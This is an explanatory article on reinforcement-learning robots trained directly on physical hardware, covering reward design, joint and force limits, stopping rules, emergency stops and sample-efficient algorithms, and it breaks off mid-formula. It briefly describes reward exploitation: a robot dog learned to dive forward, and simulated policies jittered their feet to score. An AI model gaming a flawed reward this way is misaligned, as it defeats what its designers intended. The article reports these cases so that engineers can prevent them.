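# Training robots by reinforcement learning on real hardware without simulators, and keeping the training safe

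## What it means to train a robot without a simulator

Reinforcement learning trains a machine by trial and error. To teach a robot to walk, an engineer writes a score for walking well instead of writing out the motions. The robot tries things, and a learning algorithm changes its behaviour to raise the score. Most robots that learn this way practise in a simulator, a hand-built physics program in which a virtual copy of the robot can fall thousands of times without damage. A smaller line of research trains the robot on its own physical experience. Researchers then don't have to build an accurate simulator or deal with the errors of an inaccurate one, but every mistake happens to a physical robot in a real room.

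### A robot dog learns to walk

The Unitree A1 is a four-legged robot with three motors in each leg. *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) trained a physical A1 to walk without using a simulator, and its set-up has all the standard parts.

Twenty times a second, a computer reads the robot's *state*: how far the body tilts and how fast it turns, its estimated speed, the angles and speeds of the joints, which feet touch the ground, and the previous command. It then outputs an *action*, here a target angle for each of the twelve joints, and a conventional motor controller pushes the joints towards those angles. The rule that maps state to action is the *policy*, in this case a neural network that cannot make the robot walk before training.

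After each action, the robot receives a *reward*, a single number. The A1's reward was 1 when its forward speed lay between a target and twice that target, and less outside that band, with a small penalty for spinning. A robot standing still would receive half the full reward. Choosing a reward formula is harder than it looks. In early trials, Smith and colleagues measured speed in the direction the robot's body was pointing, and the robot learned to dive forward, because a body pitching onto its head moves very fast in that direction. They switched to measuring speed along the ground. A mistake like this wastes some computing time in a simulator, but on hardware it makes the robot hit its head.

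The latest reward is a poor guide to whether an action was wise, because a long stride may score well now and end in a fall half a second later. So the algorithm trains a second network, the *critic*, to estimate how much future reward an action will bring. If $Q(s,a)$ is its estimate for action $a$ in state $s$, training pushes it towards

$$Q(s,a) \approx r + \gamma\, Q(s',a'),$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the state that followed, $a'$ is what the policy would do there, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The policy then shifts towards actions that the critic rates highly. Both networks learn from a *replay buffer*, a store of past steps from which the algorithm draws examples again and again. Reuse matters a great deal when each fresh example costs some wear on a motor.

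A robot practices in *episodes*, each of which is one attempt that runs from a starting state to success, failure or a time limit. The A1's episodes ended when its body tilted by more than 30 degrees. Something then has to put the robot back on its feet, which is called the *reset*. In a simulator, a line of code does this. Gupta, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *The ingredients of real world robotic reinforcement learning*, point out that a simulator also provides the exact state of the world and the reward directly. On real hardware, a person, a device or another policy must reset the robot, and sensors must supply the state and reward.

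### What exploration can damage

Exploration means trying actions whose results are not yet known. A learner has to explore, and at first its movements look erratic. The A1 spent its first minute or so moving its joints to random targets. Exploring this way in a simulator is harmless and very fast. Smith and colleagues cite an A1 controller that trained on 1.2 billion simulated steps, roughly four and a half months of experience, in a day. On hardware, the same erratic movements can damage the robot or its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) listed safe exploration among the field's open problems because a badly chosen action can destroy a machine or trap it in a state it cannot leave.

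Training can harm four things, and a measure that protects one may do nothing for the rest. The most obvious is the robot. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small 3D-printed walking robot built to withstand this kind of training. During its development, the feet wore through, leg housings cracked, plastic gears wore down and motors overheated. Much of this damage came from accumulated stress and repeated impacts rather than dramatic accidents. The team also cut the initial period of random movement from 5,000 steps to 2,000 (about four minutes), partly to protect the robot.

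Researchers who study walking robots give less attention to the surroundings because they can clear the laboratory floor. Even so, the Ant's feet wore a fibreboard floor into fine dust, which changed the friction the robot was learning to handle. A robot arm practising in a kitchen could break many more things.

Gupta and colleagues are right to list people separately from the robot and its environment, because training on hardware tends to bring people close to the machine. Someone has to lift the robot when it reaches the edge of the mat or untangle it from its own cable. Foam tiles that protect the robot when it falls don't protect the person who reaches in to pick it up.

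Training can also suffer when nothing is damaged. A robot wedged in a corner produces no useful experience until someone frees it. The corner is an irreversible state for that robot, meaning one from which it cannot return to normal operation by itself. Falls also take up training time. In *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) found that getting their robot upright took more than 12 seconds, longer than a whole attempt at walking. So when a paper reports fewer falls, the time saved may matter as much as the motor damage avoided.

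### A limit on average harm

One way to discourage falls is to subtract points for them. The trouble is that a learner can then buy falls with speed: if running gains enough reward, the occasional crash is worth it. A *constrained decision process* keeps harm in a separate account with its own limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d.$$

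Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r$ is the reward, $c$ is a cost (say, 1 at the moment of a fall and 0 otherwise), $d$ is the limit the designer sets, and $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over all episodes the policy might produce. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, count this among the most popular ways to state the problem. Ha and colleagues used a variant based on tilt: at each time step, the average margin between the torso's tilt and a fixed limit (15 degrees of pitch, 30 of roll) must not fall below zero.

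A limit on the average still allows failures, and they add up over a training run. Suppose that the limit is one fall per hundred episodes, and ignore the discount $\gamma$. Any single episode then has at most a 1% chance of containing a fall. But a training run of 400 episodes at that limit will have four falls on average, and if the episodes are independent, the chance of having none is below 2%. That is acceptable if the robot falls onto foam, but not if the failure is an arm swinging into someone's face. An average can also hide severity, because if the cost is the repair bill, many scratches may add up to the same total as one wrecked robot.

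Wachi and colleagues describe two stricter versions. One caps the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode, and the other requires the cost to stay under a threshold at every step with probability one. They say the cap on probability is so hard to handle directly that most work approximates it or makes extra assumptions, such as already knowing the equations that govern how the system moves. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) notes that constrained reinforcement learning normally works with the average, and adds limits aimed at the worst outcomes.

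A second gap may be more serious for training on hardware. The formula constrains the final policy, but not the policies the algorithm tries before reaching it. An algorithm that learns about falls by making the robot fall can break several legs and still finish with a policy that respects the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls for the entire training process to satisfy the limit. It also notes that methods with little prior knowledge of the robot violate the limit most in the early stage, when the network is exploring at random.

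### Four uses of a simulator, and a disputed fifth

A project can use a simulator at several points, and "without a simulator" may rule out only one of them.

People usually think of a simulator as a source of training experience. The policy learns on the virtual robot and then runs on the physical one, a step known as sim-to-real transfer. But the policy can also learn the simulator's mistakes. In early experiments by Lupu and colleagues, policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet very rapidly, which slid the virtual robot along the floor but did not move the real one forward.

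A team can also use a simulator to tune a learning algorithm's many settings, such as the size of each update or the range of motion that each joint may use. Finding good values means repeating the whole training many times, often with bad results. For one algorithm, Lupu and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings in simulation, with ten random starts each. Their hardware trials lasted 80 minutes, so doing all these runs on one robot would have taken about eight weeks of nonstop walking. The final policy still learned everything from the physical robot, but much of the trial and error had happened in simulation.

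A walking policy can learn from scratch on hardware while using helpers already trained in a simulator, such as a reset policy that gets the robot back on its feet or a network that estimates how likely an action is to end in a fall. The simulator then contributes a lot to safety, because the helpers are the part of the system that deals with danger, but its errors also carry over into them.

Finally, a simulator can be used for testing before release. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) tested their algorithm on a simulated robot, where they could measure properties such as resistance to sideways pushes, but they did not transfer any policy from it to the real robot. Such tests are better at catching gross failures than at ranking good candidates. When Lupu and colleagues moved ten simulator-trained policies onto the physical Ant, all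 of them walked in the right direction, but the one that did best in simulation came sixth.

Whether training with a *world model* counts as training without a simulator is disputed. A world model is a network that learns from the robot's own experience to predict the results of its actions. The policy then practises on these predictions, thousands of sequences at a time. *DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) reports training four robots this way "without any simulators", but also describes the world model as a "fast simulator of the environment that the robot learns autonomously". The subtitle of *Robotic World Model* (2025) calls its model a neural network simulator.

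Whether a learned world model counts as a simulator is partly a question of definition, but for safety it matters what the model contains before the first real trial. A physics program includes gravity and hard floors from the start, so a policy can learn about falling without a single real fall. A world model that starts untrained can learn about falling only from the robot's real falls. It can reduce the number of real trials, and probably the damage they cause, but it shouldn't be trusted to predict an accident unlike anything in its data. For safe exploration, then, using such a model belongs with training on hardware. This reasoning doesn't apply to a world model first trained on data from a physics program.

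### Early hardware learners, and the detour through simulation

Learning on real machines is older than the habit of simulating them first. Lupu and colleagues trace it back to a 1992 experiment in which a learner balanced a ball on a beam. The best-known early walkers come from Kohl and Stone's *Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning for Fast Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2004). They wanted a faster gait for the Sony Aibo, a toy robot dog that university teams entered in football tournaments, and they trained on real robots because no accurate simulator of the Aibo existed. Three robots timed themselves walking back and forth between landmarks, while a program made small random changes to the gait and kept adjusting it in whichever direction made them faster. People stepped in only to change batteries. After about three hours and a thousand crossings, the Aibos trotted at 291 millimetres per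 second, against 254 for the best hand-tuned gait.

This was safe because the robot had little to learn. Twelve numbers described its whole gait, and the search began from a walk that already worked. When Kohl and Stone started from random numbers, the robot moved violently and often had mechanical failures. In *Stochastic policy gradient reinforcement learning on a simple 3D biped* (2004), Tedrake, Zhang and Seung started from a blank slate, and their two-legged robot was walking within a minute. They credit this success to a drastically simplified learning problem and to the robot's body, which they modelled on passive walkers, machines whose mechanics produce a walking motion with no control.

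Neural-network policies do not have that protection, because they have far more than twelve numbers to learn. In 2018 Haarnoja and colleagues estimated that the algorithms of the time needed tens of thousands of trials. Few robots would survive that many, so researchers moved the trials into simulators. For legged robots, *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) and *Legged Robots that Keep on Learning* (2021) both give the demand for data and the safety of the robot as the reasons.

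Haarnoja and colleagues began the return to hardware. Their Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors, learned to walk in about two hours and 400 episodes. To their knowledge, no one had previously trained a neural network to walk on a real four-legged robot without some pretraining in simulation. They acknowledged that a person had to reset the robot between episodes and that the system lacked the safety layer a bigger robot would need. Training times have since dropped to an hour for Wu and colleagues and twenty minutes for Smith and colleagues, both on the A1. In 2026, however, Lupu and colleagues still described simulation as the predominant method in reinforcement learning research.

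## Preparing the robot and its limits before the first trial

The policy starts training with random weights, so it has not yet learned to avoid damaging the robot. Measures to limit damage in the first minutes must therefore be in place before training begins. Most are ordinary engineering: padding, bounds on joint angles, a few motor controller settings and a rule for when to stop. They prevent different failures, and most also rule out some behaviours the policy could otherwise learn.

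### The body and the room

A robot that is still learning to walk falls constantly, so Smith and colleagues fitted their A1 with a printed protective shell and laid tiles of dense foam on the laboratory floor. The foam grips the feet, so the robot learns to walk on a high-friction surface, and a gait learned on one surface may fail on another. Ha and colleagues report that a policy trained on flat ground could not walk on a soft mattress or on a doormat with crevices. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by training from scratch on each new surface, including a lawn and a hiking trail.

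Cables cause less dramatic but frequent trouble. The Minitaur that Ha and colleagues trained kept catching its legs in the cables for power, communication and motion capture. They hung the cables from a 1.2-metre rod, mounted 2.5 metres above the floor and hinged at one end so that it swings to follow the robot. With this setup, the robot can only train within reach of the rod.

Motors can fail even if the robot never falls. Lupu and colleagues calculated that a knee of their Open Ant needs about 0.66 newton-metres of torque when two bent legs carry the robot, and they chose a motor rated for 0.82. A cheaper version of the robot needs 0.54 but has motors rated for 0.28, so ordinary walking overloads them. In a test where a heavy weight stalled the joints, one of the cheap knee motors reached 72°C and shut down after about half an hour, while the bigger motors kept working. Oversized motors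 add cost and weight, but unlike most other measures, they don't limit what the robot can learn.

### How far a joint may move

Smith and colleagues restricted the A1's target joint angles to the range

$$[\,p - o,\; p + o\,],$$

where $p$ is the joint's angle in a default standing pose and $o$ is a fixed offset. For the three joints of each leg the offsets were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 radians, or about 11, 23 and 23 degrees. However wild the network's output, the legs are never told to go far from a standing position. In simulation the robot made no progress at all without this limit, and with it the robot still reached its target speed.

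The default pose also matters, because the whole range moves with it. Smith and colleagues had used 0.7 radians for the upper leg joint and −1.4 for the knee in simulation. After early trials on the real robot, they changed these to 0.9 and −1.8, a deeper crouch, because the robot failed less often in that pose. If the upper and lower leg are the same length, the new pose puts the hips about a fifth closer to the ground. The change required no retraining or new algorithm, but they found it only after some failures on the real robot.

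Such limits can also cap a robot's speed. A year after the A1 study, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023), in *Grow Your Limits*, trained a similar robot, the Unitree Go1, for about 80 minutes with the same fixed limits. It learned quickly and then levelled off at 0.44 metres per second. A simulated copy stopped improving at about 0.5, so the limits probably held the robot back. The team could not remove them, because the unrestricted actions were too violent to collect even a small amount of data on the real robot.

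Their answer was to start with small actions and widen the range as the robot improved. The policy is trained to maximise

$$Q(s,a) - \sigma \sum_i \max(0,\; |a_i| - \epsilon),$$

where $Q$ is the critic's estimate, $a_i$ is the action for joint $i$, $\epsilon$ is the current limit and $\sigma$ sets how much it costs to exceed it. The limit grows a little at every step. Meanwhile a second network predicts what each action will do, and when its prediction is badly wrong, the program shrinks the limit by a tenth, on the reasoning that the robot has met something unfamiliar. With this scheme the robot reached 0.62 metres per second. It also crossed a ramp and a patch of grass about twice as fast as the robot with fixed limits. The fixed-limit policy did better in one test, where the team froze a joint in a hind leg and gave neither policy time to adapt.

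In simulation, clipping each action at the growing limit led to more falls than the penalty did. *GPO* (2026), a method for legged robots that also widens the action range during training, notes that once an action hits the limit, clipping gives the learner no information about which way to change it. *GPO* instead uses a smooth function to squeeze actions into the range.

Growing limits reduce falls but are not meant to prevent all of them. Smith, Cao and Levine consider this acceptable for a small robot but possibly a serious problem for a larger one, and they do not present the method as a proper safety mechanism.

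### Stiffness and damping

The A1's motor controller turns each target angle into torque:

$$\tau = K_p\,(q^* - q) - K_d\,\dot q,$$

where $q^*$ is the target angle, $q$ the actual angle and $\dot q$ the speed of the joint. A large $K_p$ makes the joint stiff, so it follows the target closely and hits obstacles hard. A large $K_d$ damps the motion. In simulated tests of the A1, a damping value of 1 made the robot unstable and a value of 20 kept it from reaching its target speed, so the team used 10.

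Both Minitaur projects deliberately used low gains. Haarnoja and colleagues cite safety, since a soft leg yields when it hits the floor at a bad angle. But a soft leg also follows commands less exactly, which limits how sharply the robot can move. Gain values do not carry over from one set-up to another. For example, the Go1 in the 2023 study ran with a damping value of 1, which had been unstable in the A1 simulations.

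### The disagreement over smoothing

Random exploration makes commands jump back and forth, which wears out motors even when the robot stays upright. Ha and colleagues passed the Minitaur's commands through a low-pass filter, which weakens changes faster than about five cycles per second. Wu and colleagues also filtered the commands to their A1 to protect its motors. But when Smith and colleagues tried a low-pass filter on a simulated A1, the robot learned more slowly.

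Their explanation concerns what the learner can observe. A simple filter sends the motors a blend of the new command and the previous output:

$$\tilde a_t = \alpha a_t + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde a_{t-1}.$$

A filter can make the same action in the same state produce different results, depending on what came before. The critic's training rule assumes that the state and action are enough to predict what happens next, which is true here only if the state includes the filter's memory.

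This may also explain why filtering worked for the other teams. The Minitaur's policy received the joint angles and commands from the last six time steps, which contained most of the information needed to infer the filter's effect. The world model that Wu and colleagues used has its own memory. The A1 policy in the simulated test, by contrast, received only one previous command. None of these teams tested this explanation directly by varying the amount of history while keeping the robot and filter the same.

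Other evidence favours filtering. *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control* (2024) trained a two-legged robot to jump on the spot with and without a 4-hertz filter. Without it, the robot still jumped, but it jittered and earned less reward. The reward could penalise jerky motion instead, but too large a penalty may teach the robot to stand still. As a compromise, Haarnoja and colleagues smoothed the Minitaur's actions for only the first 50 episodes, when its movements were most erratic. In 2023, Smith, Cao and Levine put a low-pass filter on their own Go1.

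Filtering slowed learning in the A1 result, but that was in a simulator, where motors do not wear out, so the result can't show whether filtering is worthwhile on hardware. For a run of several hours it probably is, provided that the policy receives its recent commands as input. The filter does prevent very fast corrections, which a robot might need to catch itself after a stumble.

### Limiting the force of an arm

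A walking robot mostly needs protection from falls. An arm has to touch things to do its job, so the danger is pressing too hard. In *SERL*, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained an arm to insert a component into a circuit board. A stiff controller could bend the component's fragile pins, but a soft one made it hard to position the component quickly.

Their controller acts like a spring and a damper between the gripper and its target. Leaving out two correction terms, the force is

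$$F = k_p\, e + k_d\, \dot e,$$

where $e$ is the gap between the gripper's position and the target. If an untrained policy picks a target five centimetres below the tabletop, the gap stays large and the arm presses down hard. Lowering $k_p$ would weaken the push, but it would also make the arm less accurate everywhere. Luo and colleagues instead capped the gap at a small distance $\Delta$, which keeps the force below

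$$k_p\,\Delta + 2\,k_d\,\Delta f,$$

where $f$ is the number of controller updates per second. The factor of 2 is there because the gap could swing from one extreme to the other in a single update.

The cap works better inside the controller, which updates a thousand times a second, than on the policy's actions, which change ten times a second. For a delicate part, $\Delta$ may be only micrometres, so if the cap applied to the policy's actions, the arm would move so slowly that training would take far too long. Inside the controller, the capped target can move ahead as the gripper follows it, so the arm can travel up to 100 times $\Delta$ during one action. When the gripper meets a hard surface, it stops, and the capped target stops just beyond it. The cap therefore limits how hard the arm can push without slowing its movements through the air.

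The formula limits how hard the controller pushes but not the momentum of a fast arm at impact, so it is not enough to protect a person who reaches into the workspace.

Wu and colleagues used a cruder rule for an arm that moved balls between two bins. The arm could move up or down only while it was holding an object, and the gripper opened automatically above the correct bin. The limit on vertical movement kept the arm from driving its gripper into the bottom of the bin while searching for a ball. The rule also meant that an engineer, rather than the robot, worked out when to lift and let go.

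### Boundaries and stopping rules

Once a robot learns to walk, it will soon walk off the mat, so Ha and colleagues ended an episode when the Minitaur was close to the edge of its area and heading outwards. They had to distinguish these stops from falls when training the critic, which would otherwise learn that walking towards the edge is as bad as falling. No further reward is coming after a fall, so the critic's target is just the last reward, $r$. A robot stopped at the boundary could have kept walking in a bigger room, so the target remains $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$.

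Lupu and colleagues built the boundary into the Ant's task. The reward is the distance the robot moves in a chosen direction, and when it leaves a circle with a radius of 30 centimetres, the rewarded direction flips back towards the centre. The robot can walk back and forth like this for hours. Smith and colleagues instead picked up the A1 and turned it around. Training continued while the robot was in the air, with a reward of 0 whenever none of its feet touched the ground.

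Small areas also limit what a robot can learn. Smith, Cao and Levine suspect that their Go1 could have gone faster in a larger room, because at its higher speeds it ran out of space after only a few steps.

Ending the episode when the A1 reaches its 30-degree tilt limit keeps the robot from thrashing on its side, which would strain its motors and fill the replay buffer with useless experience. It does not prevent the fall, because the robot is usually already falling by then. The walking policy also never practises beyond 30 degrees, so the robot needs a separate policy for getting up. Wu and colleagues had no such rule. Their A1 started on its back with its legs in the air and learned to roll over, stand up and walk within an hour. When they later knocked it down with a pole, it learned within ten minutes to withstand light pushes and to roll back onto its feet after hard ones.

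Nor can a stopping rule make up for a bad reward, such as the one that taught the A1 to dive. If the robot pitches nose-down by an angle $\theta$, its speed along its own body is

$$v_{\text{body}} = v_{\text{forward}}\cos\theta + v_{\text{down}}\sin\theta.$$

If the reward uses speed along the robot's body, then when the robot pitches forward 30 degrees, half of its downward speed counts as forward speed, which rewards falling. Measuring speed along the ground removes this incentive. A tilt limit doesn't, because the robot still collects the reward on the way down. The mistake is easy to miss on paper because the two measures agree when the robot is level, but an untrained robot rarely stays level.

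### The emergency stop

The last safeguard is an emergency stop button pressed by a person. For an arm bolted to a bench, the button can reasonably just cut the power. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that a humanoid robot would collapse without power, so its emergency stop has to start a fallback controller that keeps the robot balanced and brings it to a safe posture. This may not work from every position. The paper calls a robot *stoppable* at a given moment if triggering the fallback controller then would bring it to the safe posture without a fall, a forbidden collision or a joint pushed past its limit. A monitor learns to predict whether the robot is stoppable.

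Finding the boundary between stoppable and unstoppable states means crossing it many times. The paper describes this as unsafe and impractical on hardware, so the monitor learns in simulation before running on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Even the emergency stop may therefore depend on a simulator for large walking robots. Requiring a humanoid to remain stoppable throughout training could also restrict what it learns, because it could not practise a leap that it has no safe way to halt halfway.

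### Two robots built for exploration

Two platforms from 2026 deal with wear by making the robot cheap, tough and easy to repair. The Open Ant costs about $2,200 in parts, or $500 for the version with weaker motors, and takes two to five hours to assemble. It runs from a wall socket, so training does not stop for charging.

Lupu and colleagues tested two learning algorithms on it, with five independent 80-minute trials for each. The simpler algorithm, SARSA(λ), chose among eight half-second leg movements that an engineer had designed in advance, which limited exploration very tightly. In all five trials the robot learned to walk within about an hour, at a slow 2 to 4 centimetres per second. Soft Actor-Critic, which trains a neural network, set the joint angles directly and produced stable walking in every trial on both versions of the robot. The Ant moved around more under this algorithm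 and caught its legs in its cables more often, and each time a person had to pause the trial and untangle it.

Soft Actor-Critic also limited joint movement, to 20 degrees at the knees and 45 at the hips. The Ant's knees have a full range of 70 degrees in either direction, which lets it keep walking even after rolling onto its back. The narrower range makes early exploration gentler but removes this ability.

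The team strengthened the robot as parts failed. They covered the worn feet with rubbery printed socks, reinforced the leg shells with internal ribs and added heat sinks to the motors. Vibration kept shaking a power plug loose, so they wired the supply directly to the board. When a leg broke during one trial, they repaired it within ten minutes and carried on. They also cut the initial random movement to 2,000 steps, which removed about six minutes of flailing per trial and left the average reward about the same.

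The second platform has a better record, but on an easier problem. *Physical Atari* (Javed, Modayil and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that plays video games by moving a real joystick with three motors while a camera films the screen. The whole set-up costs less than $1,000 and has run experiments non-stop for weeks without a mechanical failure. In one set of experiments, it learned six games over a total of about 145 hours, and nobody had to step in.

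The robot first needed several rounds of repairs. Its plastic gears wore out, so the team switched to metal ones. Then the joystick began to fail, although people use the same model for long periods without trouble. The cause was the motor controller, whose stiff default settings produced jerky movements. Gentler settings solved this, but if a motor got stuck, its current could now spike until someone had to restart it by hand. Javed and colleagues therefore added what they call a high-current reflex, a fast loop that checks the current in each motor. If the current exceeds 1,200 milliamps, the program sets the motor's target to its present position and switches off its torque for a millisecond.

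Javed and colleagues suggest that similar reflexes could protect other robots from their own learning algorithms. That seems plausible for stalled motors, but the reflexes would not prevent falls, a risk their joystick robot does not face. Its policy also chooses among only 18 preset positions, so it learns when to move but not how. Even so, small physical differences between two robots of identical design were enough to lower scores in all six games when the team moved trained policies from one to the other. Scores may also drop when a worn part is replaced partway through training, although the policies improved again in the two games where the team let learning continue on the second robot.

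## Learning to walk on hardware in minutes or hours

Padding and joint limits make each fall less harmful, and faster learning reduces the number of falls, because a robot does nearly all of its falling before it can walk. The clearest figures come from simulation. *STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) trained virtual copies of two humanoid robots with several versions of a learning method. In the runs that succeeded, 99% of the falls happened before the robot could walk. Dividing falls by minutes of practice gives between 28 and 40 falls a minute for every version that succeeded reliably, whether it needed 13 minutes or 66. The faster versions therefore reduced falls mainly by shortening the time before the robot could walk, and hardly made it steadier during that time.

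Smith, Cao and Levine estimate that their Go1 loses 5 to 10 seconds to each fall, enough time to collect another 100 to 200 steps of experience. Motors and gears wear even while a robot stays upright, so a shorter run also reduces that wear. Faster learning doesn't make each fall any gentler, so it helps a small robot that can survive dozens of falls much more than a heavy one that might break in its first.

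Researchers have shortened training mainly by making the robot learn more from each step it records. Some reuse each step in many training updates. Others use the steps to train a world model, then train the policy inside it.

### The two-hour Minitaur

Both approaches improved on a 2018 result by Haarnoja and colleagues, who trained the Minitaur robot. They expected falls to damage it quickly, so they needed an algorithm that could learn from little data. They used a version of *soft actor-critic*, which many later hardware projects have adapted.

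A soft actor-critic policy doesn't settle on one action for each state. It outputs a bell curve for each motor command, and the robot carries out a random draw from those curves. Wide curves mean a lot of exploration. The algorithm pays the policy a bonus for keeping them wide, by maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) - \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

Here $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ measures how likely the policy was to choose the action it took. Unlikely actions have a low $\log \pi$, so they raise the total. The average of $-\log \pi$ is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable it is, and the *temperature* $\alpha$ sets how much entropy is worth compared with reward. The critic's training target includes the same bonus:

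$$y = r + \gamma\Big[\min\big(Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\big) - \alpha \log \pi(a' \mid s')\Big].$$

The algorithm trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates, because critics tend to overestimate. The $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ in this formula are slowly changing copies of the critics, called *target networks*, which keep the target from changing sharply at every update.

The right temperature depends on the size of the rewards, and a bad choice can ruin a run. The simulated Minitaur needed a reward scale about a hundred times larger than the standard test problems did. Haarnoja and colleagues estimate that finding the setting by trial and error would take ten times as much data, or about twenty hours on the real robot instead of two. They automated the choice instead. The engineer sets a target for the average entropy, and the program raises $\alpha$ when the policy becomes too predictable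 and lowers it when the policy becomes too random. Because the target applies only to the average, the policy can still be precise when balance depends on it and act more randomly at other times.

The Minitaur learned to walk in 160,000 control steps. At 50 steps a second, that is about 53 minutes of movement, so more than half of the two hours was spent on other things, such as returning the robot to its starting place. The final gait reached 0.32 metres per second, close to the speed of the manufacturer's own controller. The robot had trained only on flat ground, but it managed a slope, a pile of wooden blocks and a set of steps in all ten attempts at each.

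Ha and colleagues later trained the same type of robot with about half as many steps. Smith and colleagues attribute the reduction to the later system updating its networks after every step, instead of recording a whole episode before learning from it as the 2018 system did. The robot therefore stopped repeating a mistake sooner.

### Twenty updates for every step

Standard soft actor-critic updates the critic once for each step the robot takes. Raising this *update-to-data ratio* is an obvious way to learn more from the same experience, and Smith and colleagues raised it to 20 for their A1. But a critic updated this often tends to overestimate how much reward actions will bring.

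The optimism comes from the target formula, which contains the critic's own estimate for the next action. Suppose that ten actions are all worth 10, and that the critic's estimates are off by about 1 in either direction at random. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 11.5 on average. The policy shifts towards that action, and the inflated value enters the target for the state before it, and later the one before that. Normally the robot soon tries the overrated action and gets a lower reward than the critic predicted, which corrects the critic. With 20 updates for every new step, the errors can spread much further before a correction arrives, and on hardware that correction may be a fall. The critic may also fit the few thousand steps in the buffer too closely, and early in training most of those steps show the robot flailing.

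Several techniques limit this. REDQ, an extension of soft actor-critic, trains a large ensemble of critics and computes each target from the lowest estimate in a small random subset. If one critic overestimates an action's value by chance, another will probably give a more ordinary estimate. The drawback is the computing time for all those networks.

DroQ gets a similar benefit with less computation by changing how the critics train. It uses *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of a network's units during each update so that an estimate cannot depend on one accidental pattern. It also uses *layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside each layer to a standard size. This probably makes estimates less likely to rise sharply for actions unlike any in the buffer.

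Smith and colleagues compared these methods on a simulated A1, with ten runs of each. Soft actor-critic with 20 updates per step and none of the methods needed about 30,000 steps to reach the target speed. This was still better than one update per step, so over-optimism slowed the learning but didn't stop it. REDQ saved about 5,000 steps. Dropout alone did about as well as REDQ, and layer normalisation alone did better than either. Smith and colleagues conclude that using one of these techniques matters more than which one is used. Dropout and layer normalisation need less computation than REDQ, which makes them the obvious choice when the training has to run on a laptop outdoors.

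Computing speed was an obstacle. The A1 acts 20 times a second, so making 20 critic updates per action required 400 updates a second. The team's first program managed 700 on a workstation but was too slow on the laptop they took outdoors. They rewrote it to run each group of 20 updates as one compiled block, which raised the speed to 2,400 a second. Their best version in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, would have limited the robot to 7.5 actions a second. They could have postponed the updates until the end of each episode, but in simulation this made learning slower and less stable.

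### Twenty minutes on five surfaces

On the foam-tiled laboratory floor, the team trained the A1 four times from scratch, and each time it learned to walk within 20,000 steps. The arithmetic is short:

$$\frac{20{,}000 \text{ steps}}{20 \text{ steps per second}} = 1{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 17 \text{ minutes},$$

$$20{,}000 \text{ steps} \times 20 \text{ updates per step} = 400{,}000 \text{ critic updates}.$$

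The second figure is slightly too high because updates began only after an initial minute of random movement. The total time was about 20 minutes, including compiling the program, turning the robot around and using a separate learned policy to get it back on its feet.

The A1 controller that trained on 1.2 billion simulated steps used 60,000 times as much experience as the hardware-trained robot. That ratio somewhat overstates the advantage of hardware training, because the simulator-trained controller could cross many kinds of terrain with a single policy, while the hardware-trained robot started learning again on each surface.

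In the laboratory runs, the A1 first shuffled slowly backwards. After five minutes it could inch forward unsteadily. After ten it took large steps but could not keep its balance, and by fifteen it had settled into a more cautious gait that kept it upright.

The team then ran the training on four other surfaces: a memory-foam mattress, a layer of bark mulch about a foot deep, a lawn and a sloping dirt trail with roots and pebbles. The robot learned to cross each in roughly 20,000 steps. On the mattress it fell much less often than on the hard floor, but its feet kept catching in the fabric cover. In the mulch, its first random movements buried the lower halves of its legs, and it learned to kick its front feet up and pull itself forward.

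These results showed that learning to walk on hardware could be quick and repeatable, at least on the one surface where the team repeated the training. The walking was slow, with a top speed that Smith, Cao and Levine later put below 0.1 metres per second. Smith and colleagues reported speed but not the number of falls, so the study gives little evidence of how much physical stress a robot undergoes in those 20 minutes.

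In longer runs, heavy reuse of data can cause loss of plasticity, in which networks that train very hard on early experience lose some of their ability to learn from later experience. To counter this in their 80-minute Go1 runs, Smith, Cao and Levine reset the networks partway through and retrained them on the same replay buffer. The robot's speed dipped at the reset, at 40,000 steps, and then recovered. Their program also restarts the gradual widening of the action limits at the reset, which should keep the untrained policy's first movements small.

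Continued training also helped the Go1 adapt to new conditions. After another 3,000 training steps, or a few minutes, it walked faster on a mattress, on grass and with one joint frozen. The extra training made little difference on a ramp.

### Practising inside a learned model

Wu and colleagues took the world-model approach with an algorithm called Dreamer. In its world model, an encoder compresses the sensor readings into a compact code. A dynamics network predicts the next code from the current one and the chosen action, and a reward network predicts the reward. A decoder reconstructs the original readings from the code. If the reconstruction fails, the code has lost information, and training adjusts the encoder.

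While the robot moves and fills the replay buffer, a separate process trains the world model on stretches of real experience and trains the policy on predicted ones. The robot never has to wait for an update to finish. Each predicted sequence is 16 steps long, which is less than a second of the A1's time. Many falls take longer than that to develop, so a critic estimates the reward that comes afterwards. Its training target is

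$$V_t = r_t + \gamma\big[(1-\lambda)\,v(s_{t+1}) + \lambda V_{t+1}\big], \qquad V_H = v(s_H),$$

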